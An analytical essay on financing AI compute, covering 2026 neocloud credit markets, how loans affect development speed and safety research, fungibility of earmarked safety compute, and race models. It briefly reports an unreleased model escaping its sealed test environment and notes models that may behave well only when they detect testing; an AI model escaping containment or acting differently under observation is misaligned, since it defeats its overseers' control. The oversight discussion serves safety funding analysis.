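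Signs of trouble had appeared before Musk's post. In September CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get its financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that investors lost confidence in CoreWeave in mid-October. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default came to imply a more than 60% chance of default within five years. Neoclouds are exposed because they depend on debt. Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026) counts ten listed neoclouds and reports that two are profitable and that the ten together owe three times their yearly revenue.

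Stronger borrowers kept raising money. The largest cloud companies had sold $296 billion of bonds by November, more than Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year. However, sales of US securities backed by data centres were 19.9% lower over three months than in the same period a year earlier. Over a similar period, the extra yield on bonds rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects and 0.18 points for major cloud companies.

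Some neoclouds also found replacements for bonds. Nebius dropped a planned bond and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Its chief executive said that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its 2027 spending, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Bonds were never the main source of money for the industry as a whole. Wells Fargo's analysts estimate that they financed about a third of AI capital spending in 2026, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*.

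Whether the squeeze slowed construction is much less clear. CoreWeave raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to deliver sooner, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). Many other projects were late, but mostly for reasons that predate the squeeze. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused by mid-October, and that the causes included power, permits and funding. In one case a delay made credit worse, rather than the reverse, when S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds after problems with power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

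Anthropic's $45 billion contract with the British neocloud Nscale shows how a financing squeeze could affect a developer. Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale fails to raise money for its West Virginia site or delivers late. More generally, an analyst at GlobalData says in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) that neoclouds may not deliver what customers have ordered if lenders pull back. A few weeks is too short a time to see this happen, because chips that go into service this winter were mostly financed before October. Any shortfall would probably appear in 2027 or 2028.

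The squeeze shows that how much a loan adds depends on the borrower and the date. A cloud giant could replace almost any lender throughout the squeeze, while an unproven neocloud could replace one much more easily in the summer than in November. A lender who steps in after others have left can ask for better terms and stricter conditions, but this is also when a loan adds the most compute.

### Does the money lead to more compute?

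A loan can get a borrower 10 more units of compute without increasing the world's supply by 10. If the supply of chips or power is fixed in the short run, the borrower's units come from other buyers. The loan adds compute if suppliers respond by building more. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units are new and the other 6 would have gone to a rival developer. Developers as a group then gain 4 units. If those 6 would have gone to ordinary businesses, developers gain all 10.

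Power and data-centre buildings were in short supply in 2026. According to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. The bank expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, and about half of that planned for 2028, to open on time. Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. A loan for chips can't do much about a missing grid connection or permit, and may only help the borrower outbid others for the sites that are ready.

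Evidence on whether chips are scarce is mixed. CoreWeave reported that rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter, which suggests that customers were competing for a limited stock. Then, in late November, SpaceX reportedly cut rents on newer Nvidia chips by up to 35%. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), published on a personal blog, credits the research firm SemiAnalysis for this report. If the report is right, some chips had become easier to get. Musk had also predicted "stranded compute" in half-finished data centres. Chips can be plentiful while places to run them are scarce, so a lender needs to know which input limits its borrower.

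In parts of Asia, a loan adds no compute until the necessary licence is granted. New American rules require licences to deliver advanced chips and to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. Lenders have responded by re-examining deals that were close to completion, including $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, according to newmoney's *Data centers στην Ασία*.

The supply of compute responds more over several years, because high prices and firm orders give chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand. A loan for machines needed next month therefore mostly moves existing compute to the borrower. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is more likely to add new compute, because it gives suppliers until about 2028 to respond.

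If the supply of chips is fixed, a donor can also slow developers down by buying some of it. *Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the most advanced chips and give academics and charities access to them. Researchers could use the chips without joining a large developer, and developers would have fewer left to buy.

A commenter asked why the nonprofit should run a data centre when it could give researchers money to spend on any cloud, or on something other than compute. The author replied that owning the chips was partly meant to take supply from the developers rather than from other cloud users, but conceded that running a data centre was probably too much overhead. Giving researchers money instead would remove most of the slowing effect, because researchers who rent from an ordinary cloud may only displace its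 other customers. Even a $5 billion chip purchase would be only about 0.7% of the four largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending, which Mint puts at $730 billion, and it may lead chipmakers to produce more.

### From compute to speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, offers a formula for the last step. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer gets through this period by accumulating research. Its research capacity at any moment is the compute it uses for capability research, raised to a power ε. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles the pace.

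The developer finishes once its capacity, added up month by month, reaches a fixed total. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so capacity doubles every twelve, a growth rate of γ = ln 2/12 per month. A developer that uses a share x of its compute for research has accumulated an amount proportional to x^ε × (exp(γT) − 1) by month T. Setting this equal to the amount on a reference path, where a share x₀ leads to arrival at T₀, gives

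exp(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (exp(γT₀) − 1)

On Gan's reference path, x₀ is 50% and T₀ is 18 months. Halving the research share to 25% cuts capacity to 71% of what it was. If compute stayed constant, arrival would take 25.5 months, but compute keeps growing, so the formula gives 22.1 months.

The illustrative loan gives the borrower 5 more units for research. Because the loan always equals 10% of the borrower's own compute, it has the same effect as raising x from 50 to 55. This 10% increase in research compute shortens the time to arrival by 16 days, or about 3%, from 18 months to about 17.5.

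The loan has that full effect only if nobody else would have lent the money. The next table compares the loan with four things that might have happened without it.

| Without the loan | Borrower's research units | Arrival without the loan | Effect of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else lends | 50 | 18.0 months | 0.53 months earlier |
| Another lender supplies 5 units, half of them for safety | 52.5 | 17.7 months | 0.26 months earlier |
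| Another lender supplies the same loan six months later | 50, then 55 | 17.6 months | 0.12 months earlier |
| Another lender supplies 10 units at once, all for research | 60 | 17.0 months | 0.47 months later |

In the third case, getting the money six months sooner saves less than four days. Early money matters little here because the model starts with a developer that is already large and whose compute grows quickly. The formula doesn't cover cases where an early loan decides whether a company survives.

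The last case supports the argument that ordinary investors would have funded the borrower anyway. The safety-minded lender displaces one who would have set no conditions, half of the loaned compute goes to safety, and the borrower slows down. But this is good for the world only if the displaced lender keeps its money out of AI. If it gives a rival the same 10 units, also for research, the rival arrives at 17.0 months in the borrower's place. The three developers together then use 165 units for research, compared with 160 if the safety-minded lender had stayed away.

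Suppose instead that supply is fixed and the borrower's 10 units come from a rival, which cuts all its activities by a tenth. The rival's research falls from 50 units to 45, and its arrival date moves back to 18.6 months. Total research stays at 150 units and the average arrival date barely changes, but the first arrival still comes half a month sooner. A lender who worries about total research would see no harm in this loan, while one who worries about when the first such system appears would see as much harm as if the chips were new. If the rival keeps its research at 50 units and serves fewer customers instead, total research also rises, to 155 units.

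The formula also gives an estimate of the slowing effect of *Just Compute*. If its $5 billion of chips cut every developer's research compute by 0.7%, arrival would be delayed by about a day.

Gan's model can also convert a change in speed into a change in risk. At full speed, a month's delay by all three developers lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by 0.083. The loan speeds up one developer by 0.53 months, which adds about 0.015 to that sum. This raises the probability of catastrophe during the period from 75% to about 75.4%, not counting any benefit from the 5 units for safety.

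Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes ε and the growth of compute. None of these inputs was measured, and he describes the numbers as a scenario. Even so, a lender can be quite wrong about ε and still conclude that 5 units of research save weeks. With the 18 months fixed, the loan brings arrival forward by about 10 days if ε is 0.25 and about 22 days if ε is 1. Doubling the reference period to 36 months also gives about 22 days. But these figures all come from the same simple model, which leaves out shortages of staff, data and ideas. Past trends are a poor guide to ε because staff, data and ideas grew along with compute.

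A general slowdown in compute would matter far more than one loan. Under Gan's equations, arrival would take 22.5 months if compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, about the same delay as halving research. If compute stopped growing, arrival would take almost 32 months. So far the credit squeeze has not slowed compute on this scale. CoreWeave's active power doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs responded to the autumn's borrowing by raising its forecast for the largest cloud companies' 2027 bond sales from $420 billion to $440 billion.

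## Estimating how much safety work a loan adds

The borrower in the illustrative loan already uses 5 units of compute for safety, and the lender asks it to use 5 of the 10 borrowed units for safety too. The borrower can comply without doing more safety work. It can give 5 borrowed units to its safety team, take back the 5 units the team was using, and put those into capability research along with the rest of the loan. Someone inspecting the borrowed chips would find safety experiments running on half of them, but the loan would have added 10 units to capability research and none to safety.

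### Fungibility

When a loan pays for something the borrower would have bought anyway, the borrower can use its own resources for something else. Economists call this fungibility, a concept that comes from research on foreign aid. If a donor pays for a school that a government would have built anyway, the government can spend the money it saves on its army, in which case the donor has in effect financed the army.

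How much aid governments shift to other uses varies a great deal. Howard Pack and Janet Rothenberg Pack found in 1990 that Indonesia spent aid largely as donors intended, and in 1993 that the Dominican Republic diverted much of its aid. In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu found that governments cut their own spending on agriculture, education and energy when they received cheap loans for those sectors, but spent loans for transport and communications as intended.

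*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu et al., 2010) estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced the government's own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government health spending. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) reanalysed the data and found no clear displacement after excluding unreliable and extreme observations, so the size of the effect is disputed.

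AI developers can probably shift resources more easily than governments can, partly because moving a chip between jobs is much easier than retraining teachers as soldiers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides to divide it, according to Tom's Hardware.

The form of the loan affects how freely the borrower can use it. A borrower can use a lump sum however it likes, so the lender should expect it to spread the new compute over its activities roughly as it spreads the rest. A request for safety spending forces new work only if it exceeds what the borrower would have spent anyway. If the borrower would have spent 5 units, asking for 8 forces at least 3 new ones, while asking for 5 forces none.

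Under a matching loan, the lender supplies one unit of safety compute for each unit the borrower adds to its usual 5. The borrower gets two units of safety compute for each one it adds, so it has more reason to add them than it would with a lump sum. But the lender has to know how much compute the borrower would have used for safety without the offer, and a developer that expects a match can gain by postponing safety work it had already planned.

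Compute that only an outside safety team can use is the hardest to divert, but the developer can still respond by cutting its own safety work and relying on the outside team.

### From compute to safety knowledge

Comparing these forms requires some rule for how compute turns into safety knowledge. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to the paper that supplied the arrival formula, assumes that safety learning proceeds at

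y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (s/s₀)^0.5

times its baseline rate. Here s₀ is what the developer normally uses for safety and s is what it uses under the policy in question. Half of baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer can learn from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute, so doubling that compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

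A developer that learns at the baseline rate and reaches the most dangerous systems in month 18 has 18 months' worth of safety knowledge by then. If it takes the loan as a lump sum and splits it in its old proportions, safety gets half a unit and safety learning speeds up by 2.4%. But capability research gets 5 units, and this brings the most dangerous systems forward to month 17.5. The developer then has 17.9 months' worth of safety knowledge, slightly less than without the loan, even though it did more safety research each month.

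If the borrower adds 5 units to safety work, learning speeds up by 20.7% and the total reaches 21.1 months. If 5 units go to capability research, the loan must add about 0.62 units of safety work to break even.

| What happens | Safety units | Capability units | Arrival (months) | Knowledge on arrival (months of baseline learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 5 | 50 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Lump sum, old proportions | 5.5 | 55 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
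| Borrower adds 5 units to safety | 10 | 55 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| Borrower withdraws 43% of that amount from its own safety work | 7.85 | 57.15 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| Borrower withdraws all 5 of its own units | 5 | 60 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Lender matches 5 units that the borrower takes from customers | 15 | 50 | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| Outside team gets 5 units, borrower gets none | 10 | 50 | 18.0 | 21.7 |

The 43% comes from the lower estimate for health aid, and nothing suggests that AI developers would shift resources at the same rate. The outside-team row assumes that the team's work is as productive as the developer's own and that the developer applies it. The matching loan adds the most safety work and uses only 5 units of the lender's compute, but it works only if the borrower accepts terms that require it to contribute 5 units of its own.

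The table also somewhat favors the loan, because it measures safety compute against the 100 units the borrower would have had without the loan. Gan defines *s* as a share of the developer's compute, so in his model extra compute speeds up learning only if safety's share rises. Applying that definition strictly raises the break-even point to about 1.2 units.

The result depends more on the assumed share of learning that needs dedicated compute. Gan also considers a case in which nine tenths of learning needs none. The break-even point is then about 3.5 units, and adding all 5 brings the total to only 18.2 months. No data show which version is right. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

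### When the danger falls

Total knowledge on arrival doesn't account for when the danger occurs. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger, but much of the danger has already passed by the final weeks. The measure also doesn't account for pace. Each step up in capability adds some danger, however fast the step, and each month that a system of a given capability is in use adds more. A faster developer spends fewer months at each level, so less of this monthly danger builds up.

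Gan's full hazard equation includes both effects. Under this equation, if the borrower in the illustrative loan keeps its old proportions, the danger from its own systems stays almost exactly the same, because the shorter exposure offsets the slightly lower knowledge. The break-even point is therefore about 0.5 added units instead of 0.62.

Suppose the borrower really adds 5 units to safety and each of the three developers causes a third of the total danger. If the borrower keeps its findings to itself, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 72.4%. If both rivals can apply the findings at once and equally well, it falls to about 65.5%. In practice, findings spread more slowly and work less well on other companies' systems, but a lender still has good reason to care whether the borrower publishes.

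These figures depend on a judgement about how productive safety research is. Gan chose its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, using numbers from the AI Futures Project's example. The figures also depend on the assumption that rivals don't speed up in response to the loan. If they did, that could reverse a small gain. Even with generous assumptions, safety compute has a limited effect in this model. In Gan's paper on races, a rule that made all three developers use 25% of their compute for safety but left them free to race would lower the probability only to 53.6%, while slowing down together would lower it to 4.1%.

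### Taking compute from customers or from research

A matching loan makes the borrower give up some of its own compute, and it matters whether that compute comes from serving customers or from capability research. Gan's paper on allocating compute examines this choice for a regulator that wants one developer to do more safety research. The regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose. In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

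If the developer takes the extra compute for safety from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. The limit then allows it to raise safety's share of its compute from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the developer takes the compute from capability research instead, each percentage point moved delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a unit of compute taken from research reduces hazard 25% more than one taken from customers.

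But delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need when the period ends. Gan therefore finds that the less harmful source of extra safety compute depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. If their share of compute would rise above 63.5% when the period ends, customers should supply the extra safety compute. Below that, slowing capability research is the less harmful way to reduce risk.

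The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to research, since a developer that devotes most of its compute to research loses little speed when it gives up a percentage point. Under Gan's rule, extra safety compute should come from research when research's share is above about 64%, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's research share could still be below 64%.

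Slowing research reduces hazard more than taking compute from customers does, but the reverse is true if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes. In that case, a slower developer spends longer exposed to danger without learning much.

Gan's results on timing are more relevant to a loan. The best schedule he tested puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range. The probability of catastrophe is 51% under this schedule, compared with 57.7% under a constant share with the same cost to customers. Chip finance tends to arrive in stages, as in Anthropic's June deal. A borrower that uses the first racks for capability research and the last for safety could meet a requirement for equal totals and still lose much of the benefit.

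Gan studies a single developer with no motives of its own, treats the rival as a fixed deadline, and assumes that a regulator can see and enforce the split. He also takes total compute as given, so his model doesn't cover a loan, which adds compute without taking it from anyone inside the company. A lender can use the model to judge which sacrifices are worth asking of the borrower, but not to predict whether the borrower will make them.

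### What developers have promised and spent

OpenAI made the best-known promise to set compute aside for safety in July 2023, when it pledged to give a new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got the promised compute, according to people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, although the team's total use never came close to 20%.

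OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and folded its work into broader research (Goldman 2024, citing Bloomberg). The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the pledge would have meant less than it seemed to, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it would have later. If a developer's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its starting compute, used for four years, is less than 4% of all the compute it uses in that time. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the share is about 0.4%. OpenAI also had until 2027 to deliver, so outsiders could not show in 2024 that it had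 broken the pledge. A lender should therefore ask for a share of the compute the borrower has at any given time, as the illustrative loan does by growing with the borrower.

Anthropic has published the most specific figure for actual use, estimating in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven work, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* supports the first interpretation.

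Research and internal use take at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending, so 6% of research compute is roughly 4% of the total. This gives some support to the 5 units in the illustrative loan. The estimate covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic's prospectus does not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

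A developer's safety spending can also jump for reasons unrelated to a loan. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sealed test environment. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A lender who had agreed in June to match any increase over OpenAI's usual safety compute would have funded work that the incident alone had made urgent.

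Monitoring of this kind is part of safety capacity, but the amount needed grows with the activity it covers. If each additional unit of capability research needed 0.2 units of monitoring, the 5 units that the loan adds would require 1 unit just to keep oversight at its previous level. A borrower could count that unit toward the 5 units of safety capacity it owes the lender, leaving 4 for safety research.

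### Is compute what safety research lacks?

The Superalignment team's rejected requests show that at least one safety team wanted more compute than it could get. Anthropic's prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. But compute may not be the scarcest of the three. Business Today reports that Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A safety team with too few people may leave borrowed machines idle or, more likely, let colleagues in capability research use them.

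AI systems that do research could change this by letting compute replace some of the missing people. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap on the task over a combined 800 hours. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

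The compute for the project cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, far less than a skilled researcher costs, though the agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people. Anthropic was testing its own product on a single problem, and the agents could measure their progress with a score. Much safety research has no such score. For instance, it is hard to know whether a model is behaving well because it has good goals or because it can tell that someone is testing it.

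The low cost raises another doubt about lending compute for safety work. Anthropic spent $18,000 on compute about every 30 seconds in the first half of 2026. If 6% of its research and internal compute went to safety throughout those six months, it spent around $360 million on safety compute, enough for almost 20,000 projects at $18,000 each. Nobody has that many well-posed safety problems with reliable scores. More compute will help much more once researchers can turn vague problems into ones that agents can work on, and can check the results. Until then, a lender may add more safety knowledge by paying people to do that work.

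### Compute for researchers outside the developers

Lending to outside researchers avoids the easiest kind of diversion, and some funders already do it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has run a computing cluster that safety researchers can use for free. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits alongside its grants. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every three hours in the first half of 2026. Loans of this size take a negligible amount of compute away from developers, so they can help only through the research they support, unlike the chip purchases proposed in *Just Compute*.

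Outside safety researchers need access as well as chips, because developers own the most capable models, their training data and the records of how the models behave inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that give some of this access to four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI will supply models at several stages of training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the compute for independent tests.

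Apollo will look for signs that training has rewarded subversion, that models have attempted it, and that OpenAI could detect it. It plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

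This arrangement solves the access problem but makes the outsiders depend on the developer again, because OpenAI provides the compute and can decline to renew it. A lender could protect the team's budget by paying for the compute separately, but the team would still need OpenAI's permission to study its models.

### Safety work that also raises capability

Some compute used for safety research will also speed up capability research. For example, Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes monitoring and debugging training runs, and finding a fault early may both prevent a dangerous model and produce a better one. When compute serves both purposes equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work, so its 6% figure for safety is conservative. A borrower that wanted to satisfy a lender could count such compute as safety work and report a higher share without changing its research.

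Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed that gains in general capability can easily pass for progress on safety. They used standard tests to score dozens of language models on general capability, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with those scores. Many correlated strongly, including results on a well-known test of truthfulness. A developer could improve on such a test just by training a larger model, then present the improvement as safety research. On other benchmarks, such as one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

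This finding is about benchmarks, and qualities that correlate with capability may still matter for safety. A more truthful model may well be safer, but a lender who pays for truthfulness adds little if it improves with scale anyway. The study also compared models from one period, so it can't show which problems will keep improving as systems become more capable.

AI-run research makes the question more pressing, since the same agents can do either safety or capability research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data cannot show whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, and they propose metrics to track it. In Gan's main case, a regulator who commits to a fixed rule without knowing how safety research works may face a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator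 could achieve. Learning whether safety work also raises capability would eliminate that difference, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it, because it would hardly change which rule is best.

For the illustrative loan, overlap does less damage than diversion. If each of the 5 added safety units also speeds up capability research as much as a unit devoted to it, the borrower arrives after 17.0 months, as it does when it diverts all 5 units. But it arrives with 20.5 months' worth of safety knowledge instead of 17.0. If the work looks like safety research but teaches nothing about safety, the result is the same as full diversion.

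## Choosing the recipient and the size of the loan

The estimates of added speed and safety work assumed that the borrower's rivals carry on as before. But a rival may respond to a loan by speeding up, slowing down or taking fewer precautions, and the response can depend on who gets the loan and how large it is. Several models of AI races cover such responses. In most of them, having more developers makes a race more dangerous, but the effect of extra compute differs from model to model.

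### Why a lead can make a developer safer

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

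If the teams know one another's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the leading team will take precautions only up to the size of its lead. If it took more, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. With a lead of 0.6, the probability of disaster is 40%. A loan that raises the second team's capability by 0.2 cuts the lead to 0.4 and raises the probability to 60%. Raising the leader's capability by the same amount instead lowers the probability to 20%. If the teams are less hostile to one another, the leader takes more precautions for any given lead.

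Adding teams usually increases the danger. Going from two teams to three raises the probability of disaster from 50% to about 67% if capabilities range from 0 to 1, the teams are fully hostile and nobody knows how capable any team is. In the one exception Armstrong and colleagues found, each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

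In this model a team's capability is a matter of luck, so a lender has nothing to finance. Later models let developers buy it.

### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, gave each developer a choice of how much compute to buy at a price r per unit. The developer uses Xₚ units to improve performance and Xₛ units to improve safety. Its performance p and safety s are

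p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. The exponent θ measures the safety-performance trade-off, the extent to which better performance makes a given level of safety harder to reach. If θ is 1, a system that performs 1% better is about 1% less safe for the same safety compute. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier to reach.

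Here s is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance. Experiments on neural networks support a formula of this kind for performance. There is less evidence that one applies to safety, and it comes from a few benchmarks.

Each developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount d. Every developer pays for the compute it bought.

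Jensen and colleagues combined the developers' risks in two ways. In their base case, each developer can cause a disaster independently of the others and whether or not it wins. In the alternative, only the winner can cause one. With three developers, each at odds of 19 to 1 against causing a disaster, the chance of disaster is 14.3% in the base case and 5% in the alternative.

Their main result about identical developers is that cheaper compute for all of them lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Putting the first formula into the second shows why. Safety is proportional to

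Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

so if a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1, and the developer has 10% more compute for each purpose. At θ = 1.5 the exponent is −0.25, and 1.1^(−0.25) is about 0.976, so the odds of a safe outcome fall by 2.4%. At θ = 0.5 the exponent is +0.25 and the odds rise by 2.4%. If each of the three developers above got 10 more units and kept its old proportions, the chance of disaster would go from 14.3% to 14.6% in the first case and 14.0% in the second.

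These figures assume that developers keep dividing their compute as before. In practice, they would shift some compute toward safety work as their systems became less safe, because additional safety work would then be worth more to them. This would make the fall in safety smaller but would not reverse it.

Jensen and colleagues studied unconditional discounts and left it to later work to study contracts that tie a discount to safety. Their formula can still show what a condition is worth. The next table applies it to the illustrative loan and covers only the borrower's own odds of safety.

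| What happens to the 10 borrowed units | Safety units | Capability units | Change in odds, θ = 0.5 | Change in odds, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower keeps its old proportions | 5.5 | 55 | +2.4% | −2.4% |
| Borrower adds 5 units to safety and 5 to capability research | 10 | 55 | +38% | +32% |
| Borrower diverts everything to capability research | 5 | 60 | −4.5% | −12.8% |

If 5 units go to capability research, the borrower has to add about 0.24 units of safety work to keep its odds unchanged at θ = 0.5, and about 0.77 units at θ = 1.5. Gan's formula for safety learning gave a break-even point of 0.62 units. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both formulas assume square-root returns to compute.

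### Very large subsidies

A lender usually helps one developer rather than the whole industry. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the lender wants. Once its rivals have no real chance of winning, that developer no longer needs to spend much on performance and can use its subsidized compute for safety.

Reaching that point takes an extreme subsidy. The following table gives solutions to their equations for two developers, each of which can cause a disaster, with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1. These values are invented, so only the pattern matters.

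| Price of compute for the favoured developer, compared with its rival's | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 10.9% |
| Half | 57% | 11.1% |
| 12% | 70% | 10.7% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 6.2% |

At half price, both developers become a little less safe. The favoured developer loses more safety because it adds performance faster than it can make that performance safe. An 88% discount still brings only a tiny benefit. In the last row, the favoured developer has more than 500 times as much compute as its rival and uses over 90% of it for safety.

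No lender could arrange this among today's developers. A developer that far ahead would have a kind of power over everyone else that the model does not treat as a drawback. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it would not strictly hold if the developer valued better performance for its own sake. Real developers value it, since a better AI system earns more from customers even when no rival is close.

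### The more productive or more careful developer

Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and a lender can halve the price of compute for either developer, both or neither. Jensen and colleagues found that the best choice depends on θ, the steepness of the trade-off. When the trade-off is moderately steep, it is best to help only the more productive developer, because this widens its lead and lets it put more effort into safety. When the trade-off is very steep, it is best to help neither, though helping only the more productive developer is still better than helping the other or both.

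With a shallow trade-off, both developers are willing to invest in safety anyway, and widening the gap between them does harm because the weaker one cuts corners to keep up. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is therefore better. If only the winner can cause one, the weaker developer's corner-cutting matters less, and helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

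A donor who cares about safety will probably be more interested in the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues first defined the careful developer as the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. In their example, a higher A means safety is easier to achieve. One developer correctly believes that A is 10, and the other thinks it is higher. If the second developer is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising it can be safer than subsidising the careful one. If it thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful one is always safer. But this does not hold if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster.

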